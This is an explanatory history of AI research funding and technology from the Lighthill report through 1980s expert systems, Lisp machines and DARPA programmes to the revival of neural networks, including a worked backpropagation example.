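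Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, made a similar case in the council's volume. He kept the letter B but had it stand for "basic" research, and argued that A and C would run out of new ideas and trained people without it. Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, attacked the report too. He compared a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of flight. Michie (1973), *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in Nature, defined the field's goal as a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found".

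Other British scientists supported Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with his conclusions and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, believed AI's main value was in explaining human thought, and suggested calling that work "cognitive science".

McCarthy wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but he conceded that the field had been only moderately successful so far. He thought too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked or what anyone could learn from it. He also acknowledged that inventors of general schemes for intelligence had made predictions that failed. The two men differed little about the field's record up to 1973, but they disagreed about whether slow progress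 on a basic question was a reason to stop funding it.

Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans or asked to see the robot when he visited Edinburgh. He also objected to Lighthill's three categories, although he had used very similar ones himself in an earlier report to the same council. There he had pictured the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have based his categories on Michie's, directly or indirectly.

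### Edinburgh's request for a PDP-10

Edinburgh wanted the council to buy it a PDP-10, a computer from the American company DEC that most US AI researchers used. In his reply to Lighthill, Michie explained that Edinburgh wanted the machine mainly for its software, though its design also suited AI. American laboratories wrote their programs and languages for the PDP-10, and British computers had no equivalent software. A group without the machine could not simply run a new American program and build on it.

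Sutherland agreed, although he had a low opinion of most British AI and thought much of it was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He wrote that without a PDP-10, a student who had trained in America could not continue the same work at home, and American visitors could not run their programs. The combinatorial explosion did not answer this argument, because Michie and Sutherland were asking for compatibility rather than speed. A machine that ran American programs could be worth having even if it searched only one step further.

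The request was probably one reason for the review, but not the only one. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that Edinburgh and Sussex were both pressing for expensive American hardware and that the council seems to have worried about the cost. The Edinburgh department was also quarrelling over access to its existing equipment. Jim Howe, who led one of its research groups, mostly blames discord among the senior staff. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the council commissioned Lighthill after learning of these quarrels. According to Communications of the ACM, the review's specific purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

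Agar found in Lighthill's papers that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. He also argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The council could therefore choose a reviewer whose views already suited it, without needing to tell him what to think. A dispute over a costly computer made a review more likely, but the published survey cannot show how much the computer mattered to Lighthill, because he removed his comments on particular British projects.

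Edinburgh did get to use a machine of this kind. By 1977 David Warren and his colleagues had written a compiler for the logic language Prolog on the DECsystem-10, the later name of the PDP-10. Alan Bundy, another Edinburgh researcher, was still using a DECsystem-10 when he circulated a description of the department, Bundy (1983), *Edinburgh AI Dept*. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, says that the compiler "paved the way for the widespread use of Prolog". This is good evidence for Michie's view of the machine's value, though the compiler came from a group working on logic rather than from his work on robots.

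### What Britain lost

Basic AI research in Britain soon ran short of money. Edinburgh reorganised in 1974, putting Michie in a small separate unit and most of the others in a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff.

Robotics lost the most, but Freddy II, a robot that could find the parts of a wooden toy in a heap and assemble them, ran until 1976. The department then concentrated on automated reasoning, models of human thinking and computer programs for teaching children. These subjects needed less special equipment than a robot with its own vision system. The department also began teaching undergraduates, which helped the field survive. Longuet-Higgins supervised the 1977 doctoral thesis of Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped revive neural networks.

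Lam thinks the report's reputation did more damage than its contents, especially among the many people who had never read it. He had sat on a government research board and a jury in the same period, and noticed that both were relieved when one member offered a definite opinion. Lighthill gave the funding committees such an opinion, and they remembered that he was against AI, although he had supported two of his three categories.

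Lighthill was pleased with the result. In a 1982 letter he claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish while "Michie moved to the sidelines". That same year Needham, who had sided with Lighthill in 1973, and a colleague recommended that the council significantly improve Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The recovery came with the Alvey Programme, a government information technology scheme launched in 1983, which helped the department grow from four academic staff to fifteen.

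More British money would probably not have produced a general-purpose problem solver or a robot with ordinary human skills. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one, and it continued through the 1970s, but nobody there built either. More money could have kept a British team together and trained more students, which would have given the Alvey Programme more people to start with.

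### The end of open-ended US grants

ARPA's open-ended support for its favoured AI laboratories became harder to defend during the Vietnam War, when many Americans objected to military influence over universities. In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment as part of the law authorising military procurement and research for fiscal year 1970. It barred the Department of Defense from using that money for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function".

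Communications of the ACM dates a law restricting ARPA in this way to 1973, as many histories of AI do, and connects it with the agency's renaming as DARPA. The date looks like a mistake for 1969, and the agency took its new name in March 1972. The date matters because the strict rule lasted only a year. In 1970 Congress replaced it with a milder one, which required only a potential relationship to a military function in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. A manager who wanted to support basic AI research could have met that test fairly easily.

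The law therefore explains only part of the change. It made officials more careful, and the NSF took over more responsibility for basic research, but much depended on who ran DARPA. George Heilmeier, an engineer who became its director in 1975, pressed the AI laboratories to explain what military problems they would solve. SRI's project on the robot Shakey had ended in 1972, but its researchers kept DARPA as a sponsor by choosing a narrower problem with an obvious customer. By the late 1970s they were using DARPA money to build a program that answered questions in English about Navy ships.

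### Speech understanding

DARPA's speech research had specific targets from the beginning. In 1971 the agency started a five-year programme, costing about $15 million and based on a plan by a group under Allen Newell. The goal was a program that, by 1976, could understand continuous speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It would have a 1,000-word vocabulary, an artificial grammar and a narrow subject, and it had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. It was allowed to take a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer that executed 100 million instructions a second.

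Carnegie Mellon built the two best-known speech-understanding systems. One of them, Hearsay-II, had separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and phrases, which exchanged hypotheses through a common store called a blackboard. If one module found a likely word, another could use the grammar to predict the neighbouring words, and a third could check those predictions against the sound.

Harpy had a simpler design. Its builders combined every permitted sentence and every expected pronunciation into one large network, and the program searched for the path that best matched the recording. To keep the search manageable, it dropped all but the most promising paths at each step. If 33 words are possible at each point in a sentence, six words can form about 1.3 billion sequences, but a program that keeps only the 100 best partial sentences compares just 3,300 continuations for each new word. The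 program makes a mistake if the correct sentence matches the recording poorly at first and is dropped.

Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, compared the final systems in 1977:

| System | Builder | Sentences understood | Average number of words possible at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 95% | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 91% | 33 |
| Hearsay-II, with a harder grammar | Carnegie Mellon | 74% | 46 |
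| HWIM | Bolt Beranek and Newman | 44% | 195 |
| SDC system | System Development Corporation | 24% | 105 |

Harpy met the accuracy target with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and five speakers. It understood about twice the share of sentences that HWIM did and four times the share that the SDC system did, but those two attempted harder tasks. HWIM's task allowed about 195 possible words at each point in a sentence. At that rate, there are about 55 trillion possible six-word sentences, over 40,000 times as many as in Harpy's task. The original targets set no minimum for the number of possible words at each point, so a team could meet them by choosing a restrictive grammar.

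The speed target had a similar weakness, because it assumed a future computer. Harpy needed about 28 million instructions to process one second of speech. That would have taken less than a third of a second on the computer the planners had imagined, but it took more than a minute on Carnegie Mellon's PDP-10, which executed around 0.4 million instructions a second. A military officer who asked Harpy a short question in 1976 would have waited several minutes for the answer.

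The researchers proposed another five years of work, and DARPA declined. The programme had run for its full term, although some popular accounts say the agency cancelled it in 1974 because it felt deceived. DARPA most likely stopped because a system could meet the targets and still be no use to the armed forces, and Heilmeier wanted practical results. Merit played a larger part in Harpy's lead over Hearsay-II, since both systems came from the same university and had the same sponsor and the same kind of computer. Harpy borrowed its single network from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program whose statistical approach later dominated speech recognition.

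### Was this an AI winter?

Interest in AI did not fall between 1974 and 1980, although many histories call those years the first AI winter, meaning a period of sharply reduced funding and interest. According to Communications of the ACM, SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society (the ACM), had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s.

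These figures count group members, not grants or jobs. Membership could have grown while the leading laboratories were short of money, and no comparable series for total AI funding in these years settles whether that happened. The word "winter" fits Britain better, because a department that had been one of the world's few centres of AI was down to four academic staff. Howe uses the word for the British decade after Lighthill.

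In the United States, only particular agendas lost their sponsors, including machine translation, speech understanding and general-purpose robots. Programs that applied detailed knowledge to one subject did well, as Lighthill had predicted, and the National Institutes of Health became a new sponsor of medical work by DENDRAL's successors at Stanford. AI also spread to many universities that had never had a large ARPA contract and so had little to lose when the terms changed.

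The idea of a general AI winter may come partly from who wrote the history. The people at the few laboratories with big contracts felt the change in funding most, and they were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. They remained prominent in the field. At the main international AI conference in 1977, which drew nearly 1,000 people, six of the nine invited papers were by Simon, Minsky, McCarthy or researchers whom Simon and his former student Edward Feigenbaum had trained.

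## 1980 to 1993: expert systems, Lisp machines and the collapse of their market

Symbolic programs that applied detailed knowledge to one subject had done well in the 1970s. In the 1980s companies sold them as expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. Governments in Japan, the United States and Britain funded the idea, and several firms built computers specially for it. By 1993 most of these computer makers had failed or gone into other work.

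### Three rules and one order

An expert system has two parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules, and the inference engine is a general program that finds which rules fit the facts and carries them out. Suppose a specialist at a computer company supplies three rules for checking customers' orders:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
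3. If a controller has no slot yet and no cabinet has a free slot, add an empty cabinet.

A customer orders a disk drive and one cabinet, and other parts already fill the cabinet. The engine compares all three rules with these facts and finds that only rule 1 matches, so it adds a controller to the order. On the second pass only rule 3 matches, so it adds a second cabinet. On the third pass rule 2 matches, and the engine puts the controller in the new cabinet. After that no rule matches and the order is complete. The programmer didn't specify the order 1, 3, 2. If the first cabinet had had room, the engine would have used only rules 1 and 2.

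An engineer can add a rule without rewriting the engine, and can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. The engine is also reusable. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford removed the medical rules from MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, which left a "shell" that could hold rules about other subjects. But the program can't handle anything its rules leave out. If the second cabinet needs its own power supply, every such order will be wrong until someone writes a fourth rule.

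### XCON and the boom

A typical order for DEC's VAX-11/780 computer listed about 90 components, chosen from 420, and customers often left out something the machine needed to run. DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program for checking orders, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. DEC then turned to John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, whose program R1 became better known as XCON.

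*R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports that the program had 772 rules. The number that later accounts usually quote is 480, which counts only the rules for configuring computers. The rest held more general knowledge needed to apply those rules. On average, any of three rules could follow a given rule, and an order took about 1,000 steps, so the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described made it infeasible to try every sequence. The program rarely had to try more than one, because its conditions were so specific that a rule applied only when its action was a correct next step. It used trial and error only to arrange modules along a shared connection. In many other tasks, even a specialist can't tell which step is right without looking ahead.

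The first version took about four months. John McDermott had five or six days of tutoring from DEC's specialists, studied two manuals and wrote fewer than 200 configuration rules. Over the next four months the specialists pointed out mistakes, and the number of rules almost tripled. In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After corrections it got all 50 right. Retesting the program on the same orders was a weak test, but DEC was satisfied, and by the middle of 1980 the program had configured more than 500 other orders.

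By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University, which puts the saving at $25 million a year. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Either sum was enough to impress other companies. XCON ran on a PDP-10, the machine that Edinburgh had wanted in 1972, so it needed no special hardware. DEC funded the program, which John McDermott wrote in a programming language that DARPA had paid for.

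Investors and employers rushed into expert systems. Companies offered salaries of $30,000 to lure students out of graduate school, and one founder remembered new expert-system companies starting at about one a week. Their products varied widely. Software Memories' *AI memories* recounts a United Airlines speaker's claim in 1984 that a pricing system was gaining the airline over $100 million a year. It also recounts that Teknowledge, a leading start-up, usually demonstrated its product with a wine adviser of about 40 rules.

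### Four programmes

In the early 1980s Japan announced a project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason and understand human language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for a national plan on the scale of the space shuttle. He had also co-founded three companies that stood to gain from such a plan. Similar fears led the United States and Britain to start new programmes.

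| Programme | Years | Money | Technical bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 to 1992 | About ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million | Programs written as logical statements, on parallel machines designed to run them |
| Strategic Computing, DARPA | 1983 to 1993 | $1.0 billion | Chips, parallel machines, AI software and military applications, all developed together |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983 to 1988 | About £350 million, including £200 million from the government | Joint work by companies and universities on chips, software and "intelligent knowledge-based systems" |
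| MCC, United States | From 1982 | Tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly from member companies | Shared long-term research, including a huge base of everyday knowledge |

The Japanese project built working parallel machines and the software to run them, but the machines could not run ordinary commercial programs, and hardly anyone outside the project used them. The American programme is the best documented of the four, thanks to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished. They conclude that the Fifth Generation improved Japan's computing infrastructure, but that the American lead in AI and software grew during the same decade. The American programme can take only part of the credit for that, since even some of its supporters thought Japan had been heading in the wrong direction anyway.

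The Alvey programme revived AI in British universities, including Edinburgh, partly under a label that avoided the term "artificial intelligence", whose reputation Lighthill had damaged. It did not save the British computer industry. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, the largest British computer maker.

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a consortium of American companies. Its best-known AI project was Cyc, led by Doug Lenat. Expert systems failed on questions outside their narrow subjects, and Lenat wanted to fix this by giving a program the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because readers already have it. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, he expected the program to know enough to learn the rest by reading.

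According to Communications of the ACM, Lenat had 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. These look like totals for the whole consortium, which also worked on chip packaging, chip design and software engineering. Four hundred people working for ten years would be 4,000 person-years, twice Lenat's estimate for building all of Cyc. Cyc's own team probably numbered in the dozens, so it must have cost a fraction of the total.

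Cyc never became able to learn by itself, partly because such a large body of knowledge proved impossible to keep consistent. When MCC began to collapse in 1994, the project moved to a private company, which later licensed a collection of 30 million rules.

### Strategic Computing's bet on faster machines

DARPA's planners believed that AI was ready for practical use and mainly lacked computing power. Robert Kahn, who conceived the Strategic Computing program, pictured it as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make faster machines possible, the machines would run better AI software, and the software would go into military systems at the top. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress and the armed services would not pay for anything vague, so he insisted on three specific applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and systems to help naval commanders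 plan.

The plan's applications began at the same time as the research they were supposed to use, so their builders had to make do with existing technology.

DARPA wanted expert systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 of them a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Faster machines could provide the speed but not the rules. The early work on MYCIN had taken twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years.

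DARPA therefore also paid for general-purpose tools for building expert systems faster. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two young Californian companies that Feigenbaum had helped found, won the main contracts. Teknowledge delivered its tool late, and the tool failed to combine all the abilities the company had promised. It was also written in Lisp, while General Motors, one of Teknowledge's main investors, wanted its expert systems in C, a more common language. IntelliCorp improved its existing product but never produced a general tool. Both companies survived by building custom systems for individual clients.

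Systems built for a particular customer did better. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, developers worked beside naval officers on a program that tracked the condition of ships and helped assign them. By 1987 it completed in 90 minutes work that took the staff about 15 hours. Speech recognition also beat its targets, largely with statistical methods.

In the summer of 1987 the self-driving vehicle crossed open country, steering around gullies and bushes on a route it had planned from a digital map. In a formal demonstration that November, it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road, against a target of 10. A review panel met the next day, and one member complained that the builders spent their time on demonstrations instead of testing new research. DARPA dropped the remaining targets and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.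 The Army had shown little interest, and one officer objected that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white.

Strategic Computing came close to testing whether symbolic AI was held back by a lack of hardware or a lack of ideas. Roland and Shiman find that faster computers clearly helped with speech and language, but helped least with computer vision and did not produce a general expert system. This is evidence against the view that symbolic AI needed only better hardware. The test was imperfect because budget cuts kept some of the new parallel machines from the projects that were supposed to use them.

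### What a Lisp machine did

Most American AI researchers wrote in Lisp, and in the late 1970s most of them shared large DEC computers that could not address enough memory for big Lisp programs. DARPA paid for a project at MIT to build a single-user computer that ran Lisp well. Two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc., grew out of the project, and Xerox and Texas Instruments also entered the market.

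On an ordinary processor, the same pattern of bits may stand for a number or for the address of a list. In many languages the programmer states in advance what kind of data each variable will hold, so the compiler can choose the right instruction. Lisp lets a variable hold any kind of data, so the computer has to check what kind it is while the program runs. To add *a* and *b*, it has to check whether each is a whole number, add them and check that the result fits, which can take half a dozen instructions.

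A Lisp machine attached a type tag to each word of memory, a few extra bits that recorded what kind of data the word held. The Symbolics 3600 used 36-bit words, with up to 32 bits for the data and the rest for tags. Its circuits checked the tags of two values while adding them. If both were ordinary whole numbers, as they usually were, the result was ready at once. Otherwise, the processor switched to a routine for other kinds of numbers or reported an error.

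Lisp's automatic memory management starts from the data in use, follows the addresses in it to other data, repeats the process from there, and reuses any memory it never reaches. Type tags made this easier by distinguishing addresses from numbers. The Symbolics machine also had circuits that tracked which parts of memory contained addresses of recently created data. Most discarded data is recent, so the system could frequently reclaim memory from the newest data without searching all the older data.

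Lisp machines cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. In 1984 DARPA began buying them in bulk for its researchers. Its first order was 30 machines from Symbolics for $2.76 million, or about $92,000 each after a discount of roughly 35%. It eventually bought about 100 machines, 83 of them from Symbolics.

### How the lead disappeared

Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp five times as fast as an ordinary workstation, and that ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months. After 18 months the lead is 2.5 times, and after 36 months it is 1.25. In general, a lead of *L* lasts for *D* × log₂ *L*, where *D* is the doubling time. In this example, the lead lasts 1.5 × 2.32, or about three and a half years.

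This assumes that the Lisp machine's speed stays the same. If its makers doubled that speed every three years, the lead would last twice as long, about seven years. But they could spread the cost of designing a new processor over only a few customers, while workstation makers sold to every kind of engineer and scientist.

Price shortens the lead much more. Roland and Shiman report that Lisp machines cost three to four times as much as the new workstations, even with DARPA's discount. A machine that is five times as fast and four times as expensive delivers only 1.25 times the speed per dollar, and ordinary chips make up that difference in less than six months. A researcher who needs one very fast machine may still prefer it, but a laboratory buying machines for twenty people probably will not.

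By early 1986, DARPA's researchers were already choosing general-purpose workstations. The agency bought 23 from Sun Microsystems in February, and by June 45 were on order. DARPA may have made the switch easier by insisting that every machine it bought run Common Lisp, a standard version of the language. The standard let researchers share programs and made it simpler to move them to another maker's computer. Lisp Machine Inc. went out of business in 1987, Xerox and Texas Instruments gave up their Lisp machines, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

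Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* says that most of the scheme's money went on machines that were essentially obsolete within a couple of years, though it adds that "mistake" is probably an unfair word with hindsight. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the scheme, said that DARPA had bought what the researchers asked for. That is true, but DARPA had relied on the judgement of researchers who had little experience of hardware outside their own field.

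Hooker's hardware lottery does not describe this case well, because ordinary computers overtook the machines built for symbolic AI even though a wealthy sponsor had helped to build them. Ordinary workstations now ran Lisp well enough for researchers to continue the same work for less money.

### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT, proposed a much more radical computer for symbolic AI in 1981. He said he wanted to build a thinking machine "that could be proud of me". Hillis divided the memory into tens of thousands of small pieces and gave each piece a very simple processor. All the processors carried out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data, and a network let any processor send a message to any other.

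Hillis had in mind a semantic network, a web of concepts joined by links such as "is a kind of" or "has the colour". If each processor holds one animal and its links, the machine can find the grey animals with trunks by sending every processor two instructions: mark the animal if it has a link to "grey", then remove the mark if it has no link to "trunk". These instructions take as long for 60,000 animals as for ten. An ordinary processor would have to check the animals one after another.

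DARPA agreed in 1984 to pay $3 million for a version with about 16,000 processors, with an option for a larger one. This helped Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, raise another $16 million from private investors. The full machine, with 65,536 processors, was complete by the end of 1985, well ahead of schedule.

Users of the Connection Machine soon found work for it outside AI. To calculate how air flows over a wing, a program can give each processor a small region of air. All the processors then repeatedly update their regions at the same time, using the values of neighbouring regions. Such a calculation can be divided into as many pieces as there are processors. The expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules, too few to occupy 65,536 processors, and large collections of everyday knowledge like Cyc did not yet exist.

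The first Connection Machine had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which scientific calculations need. DARPA had been anxious not to appear to sponsor a competitor to Cray, the leading maker of scientific supercomputers. In 1987 the agency nevertheless paid to upgrade the design, and the second model gained floating-point hardware, a clock twice as fast and much more memory. It could sustain 2 billion to 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems. Stephen Squires, who ran DARPA's programme for new computer designs, now wanted a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second.

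Thinking Machines depended heavily on government. Commercial customers bought only about a tenth of its machines, and many of the machines in research laboratories seem to have sat idle for lack of software. Its annual profit never exceeded $1 million. It lost $20 million in 1993 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Roland and Shiman mention several other possible reasons for its failure, including extravagant spending, competition from Cray and Intel, and Hillis's pursuit of speed over sales. The Connection Machine had shown that a computer with tens of thousands of processors could work, but had not shown that one was useful for symbolic AI.

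### Why the market collapsed

In 1984, at the height of the boom, Yale professor Drew McDermott introduced a panel at the main American AI conference by describing a "deep unease" that excessive expectations would end in disaster. In his worst case, within five years Strategic Computing would fail because its vehicles did not work, the Fifth Generation would also fail, every start-up would close, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people called this the "AI winter".

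Much of this happened, though the vehicle did roll and a few start-ups survived. Several setbacks in the same few years damaged different parts of the field.

Maintenance costs did the most harm to the market for expert-system software. The three rules for computer orders show why these costs were so high. Suppose the company introduces a cabinet whose slots do not fit older controllers. Rule 2 will now put an older controller in a slot where it does not fit, and Rule 3, which should add another cabinet, will not apply because there is still a free slot. One new product has made two rules wrong, and such errors are much harder to find in a system with thousands of rules. According to Middlesex University, XCON needed expensive rewriting to keep it working.

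By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, far less than the savings DEC claimed, so XCON was probably worth maintaining. But a company that could save only $2 million a year would have spent all of it on a third of that staff. Many buyers of systems meant to replace scarce experts found that they had to hire AI specialists, whose wages had been driven up by a shortage.

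Companies began selling relational databases at about the same time as expert systems. Relational databases also came out of ambitious research projects and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities, but they became standard in almost every large company. Oracle, the best-known vendor, grew into one of the world's most successful businesses. This is the best evidence that expert systems had a weakness of their own, since it shows that new software from universities could succeed in the 1980s if ordinary companies could use and maintain it.

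Cheaper hardware mainly hurt the makers of Lisp machines. It did not make expert systems any worse, but the failure of well-known AI companies frightened investors who did not distinguish between selling Lisp machines and selling expert systems.

The federal budget cuts of 1986 hurt AI less than other parts of Strategic Computing. After Congress passed a law to reduce the deficit, the main office running the programme had its share of the budget cut from a planned $123.5 million to $83.4 million. But the managers protected AI, whose funding fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and rose to $22.9 million the next year. Funding for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million.

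The serious, deliberate cut to AI came later, after Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took charge of DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He thought AI was possible in principle but lacked basic ideas that money could not produce to order. More effort with current methods would not help, he argued, because however hard one beats the galley slaves, "you are not going to row to the moon". The office's total budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz favoured parallel computers and put a little money into neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely ignored.

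Schwartz argued that expert systems owed their success to clever programming for one subject at a time rather than to any general principle of intelligence. Lighthill had said something similar in 1972. Robert Simpson, one of DARPA's AI managers, replied with a list of more than eighty AI systems that were in use or at the prototype stage. The two men were judging different things, since a program can be useful without revealing a general principle. Schwartz was not neutral, because he had helped develop a parallel computer, but the failure of the general-purpose tools supported his argument.

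DARPA's change of mind also came too late to have started the collapse, though its cuts made the slump worse. Its researchers had been turning away from Lisp machines since early 1986, and the first manufacturer failed in 1987. In the early 1990s DARPA made high-performance computing its goal, and Strategic Computing ended quietly in June 1993.

This slump was much broader than the cuts of the 1970s. References to artificial intelligence in English-language books peaked in the late 1980s and had fallen to less than a third of that level by 2010. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

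### What survived under other names

The AI methods that survived are hard to count because successful ones tended to lose the AI label. Allen Newell once worked on software for running an aircraft carrier. When a colleague asked him how much AI it contained, he answered "none". Roland and Shiman suggest that for researchers like Newell, a method stopped being AI once it had a practical use. Products that kept the label still sold, and the US Department of Commerce estimated worldwide sales of AI systems at about $900 million in 1994.

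Rule-based programming continued as "business rules" software, which banks and insurers use to apply their policies to loans and claims. Many of these products use a matching method called Rete, which Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon for the family of languages that John McDermott used to write R1. Rete stores which conditions already hold and rechecks only what has changed, so the time R1 took for each step barely depended on how many rules it had. Ordinary sales software, known as product configurators, now does XCON's task of making sure that the parts of an order fit together.

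Other ideas passed into general programming. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky proposed "frames", which describe a type of thing once and let more specific types inherit the description. Designers of programming languages developed much the same idea at about the same time, and inheritance is now standard in languages such as Java and Python. Both also manage memory automatically, as Lisp did from its early days, and they do it on ordinary processors.

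## 1982 to 2005: neural networks and statistical methods while AI was out of favour

While companies were still buying expert systems, a scattered group of psychologists, physicists and engineers went back to neural networks. In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist at Caltech, described a network that could recover a whole stored pattern from part of it, and his work drew many newcomers to the subject. But researchers still had no widely known way to train more than one layer of weights, which Widrow and Rosen had looked for in the 1960s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method for doing this, known as backpropagation, in Nature.

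### Backpropagation, step by step

Backpropagation needs units whose output varies smoothly, unlike the on-or-off units of a perceptron. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, called its bias, and turns the total *z* into an output between 0 and 1:

σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 5 gives 0.99 and a total of −5 gives 0.01.

Take a network with two inputs, one output unit, and two "hidden" units, A and B, in between. Suppose it starts with these weights:

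| Unit | Weights on its two inputs | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 2 | −1 |
| B | 2 and 2 | −3 |
| Output | 2 from A, −2 from B | −1 |

The task is exclusive-or. In the first example only the first input is on, so the right answer *t* is 1.

1. The program runs the network forwards. A's total is 2 − 1 = 1, so its output is 0.73. B's total is 2 − 3 = −1, so its output is 0.27. The output unit's total is 2 × 0.73 − 2 × 0.27 − 1 = −0.08, so the network's answer *o* is 0.48.
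2. It calculates an error signal for the output unit, δ = (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*). This is 0.52 × 0.25 = 0.13. The second factor is the slope of the curve, which measures how far a small change in the total would move the answer.
3. It passes the signal back through the same weights. A hidden unit with output *h* and weight *v* to the output unit gets the signal δ × *v* × *h*(1 − *h*). For A this is 0.13 × 2 × 0.20 = 0.05, and for B it is −0.05. A's output should have been higher and B's lower.
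4. It changes each weight by a step size η, times the signal of the unit the connection leads to, times the value that came through the connection. With η = 1, A's weight on the first input rises to 2.05 and B's falls to 1.95. The weights on the second input stay the same, because that input was off. Each bias changes by η times its unit's signal.

With the new weights, the network outputs 0.55 for the same example, up from 0.48. The third step works out what a hidden unit should have output, which people training networks in the 1960s had no way to do.

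Training repeats these steps for all four pairs of inputs, usually thousands of times. It can end with weights like the starting ones multiplied by five, which give these results:

| First input | Second input | A | B | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

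A is on when at least one input is on, B is on only when both are, and the output is on when A is on and B is off.

A program could also find the corrections by changing one weight at a time and running the network again, but that takes a run for every weight. Backpropagation finds them all with roughly as much computation as two or three runs, however many weights there are. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule for a single layer, it is not guaranteed to find weights that work, even when they exist.

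Paul Werbos had set out backpropagation in a doctoral thesis at Harvard in 1974, well before the *Nature* article. Alspector and Dietterich (2020) write in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* that several groups arrived at similar methods in 1986. Werbos's thesis weakens the argument that neural networks had been held back only by a missing idea. For at least part of that time, the idea existed, but hardly anyone had the interest, or a fast enough computer, to show what it could do.

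### Cheap computers and an old sponsor

Rumelhart and Hinton belonged to the Parallel Distributed Processing group, which began at the University of California, San Diego and published a two-volume book on neural networks in 1986. The Nature article lists two sponsors. The Office of Naval Research had paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron. The System Development Foundation was a private charity funded by the sale of the company that had built one of DARPA's speech systems.

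The neural network revival took place largely outside the AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Rumelhart, for example, was a psychologist. Olazaran cites a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers in which 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and only 18% from computer science. Most of them therefore did not need the approval of symbolic AI's leaders.

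They also had their own computers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) lists cheap, powerful machines among the main causes of the revival, along with better theory and advances in neuroscience. It compares machines by how many connections they could store and how many they could process each second:

| Machine | Type | Connections stored | Connections per second |
|---|---|---|---|
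| PC/AT | Personal computer | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Symbolics | Lisp machine | 10 million | 35,000 |
| VAX | Minicomputer | 32 million | 100,000 |
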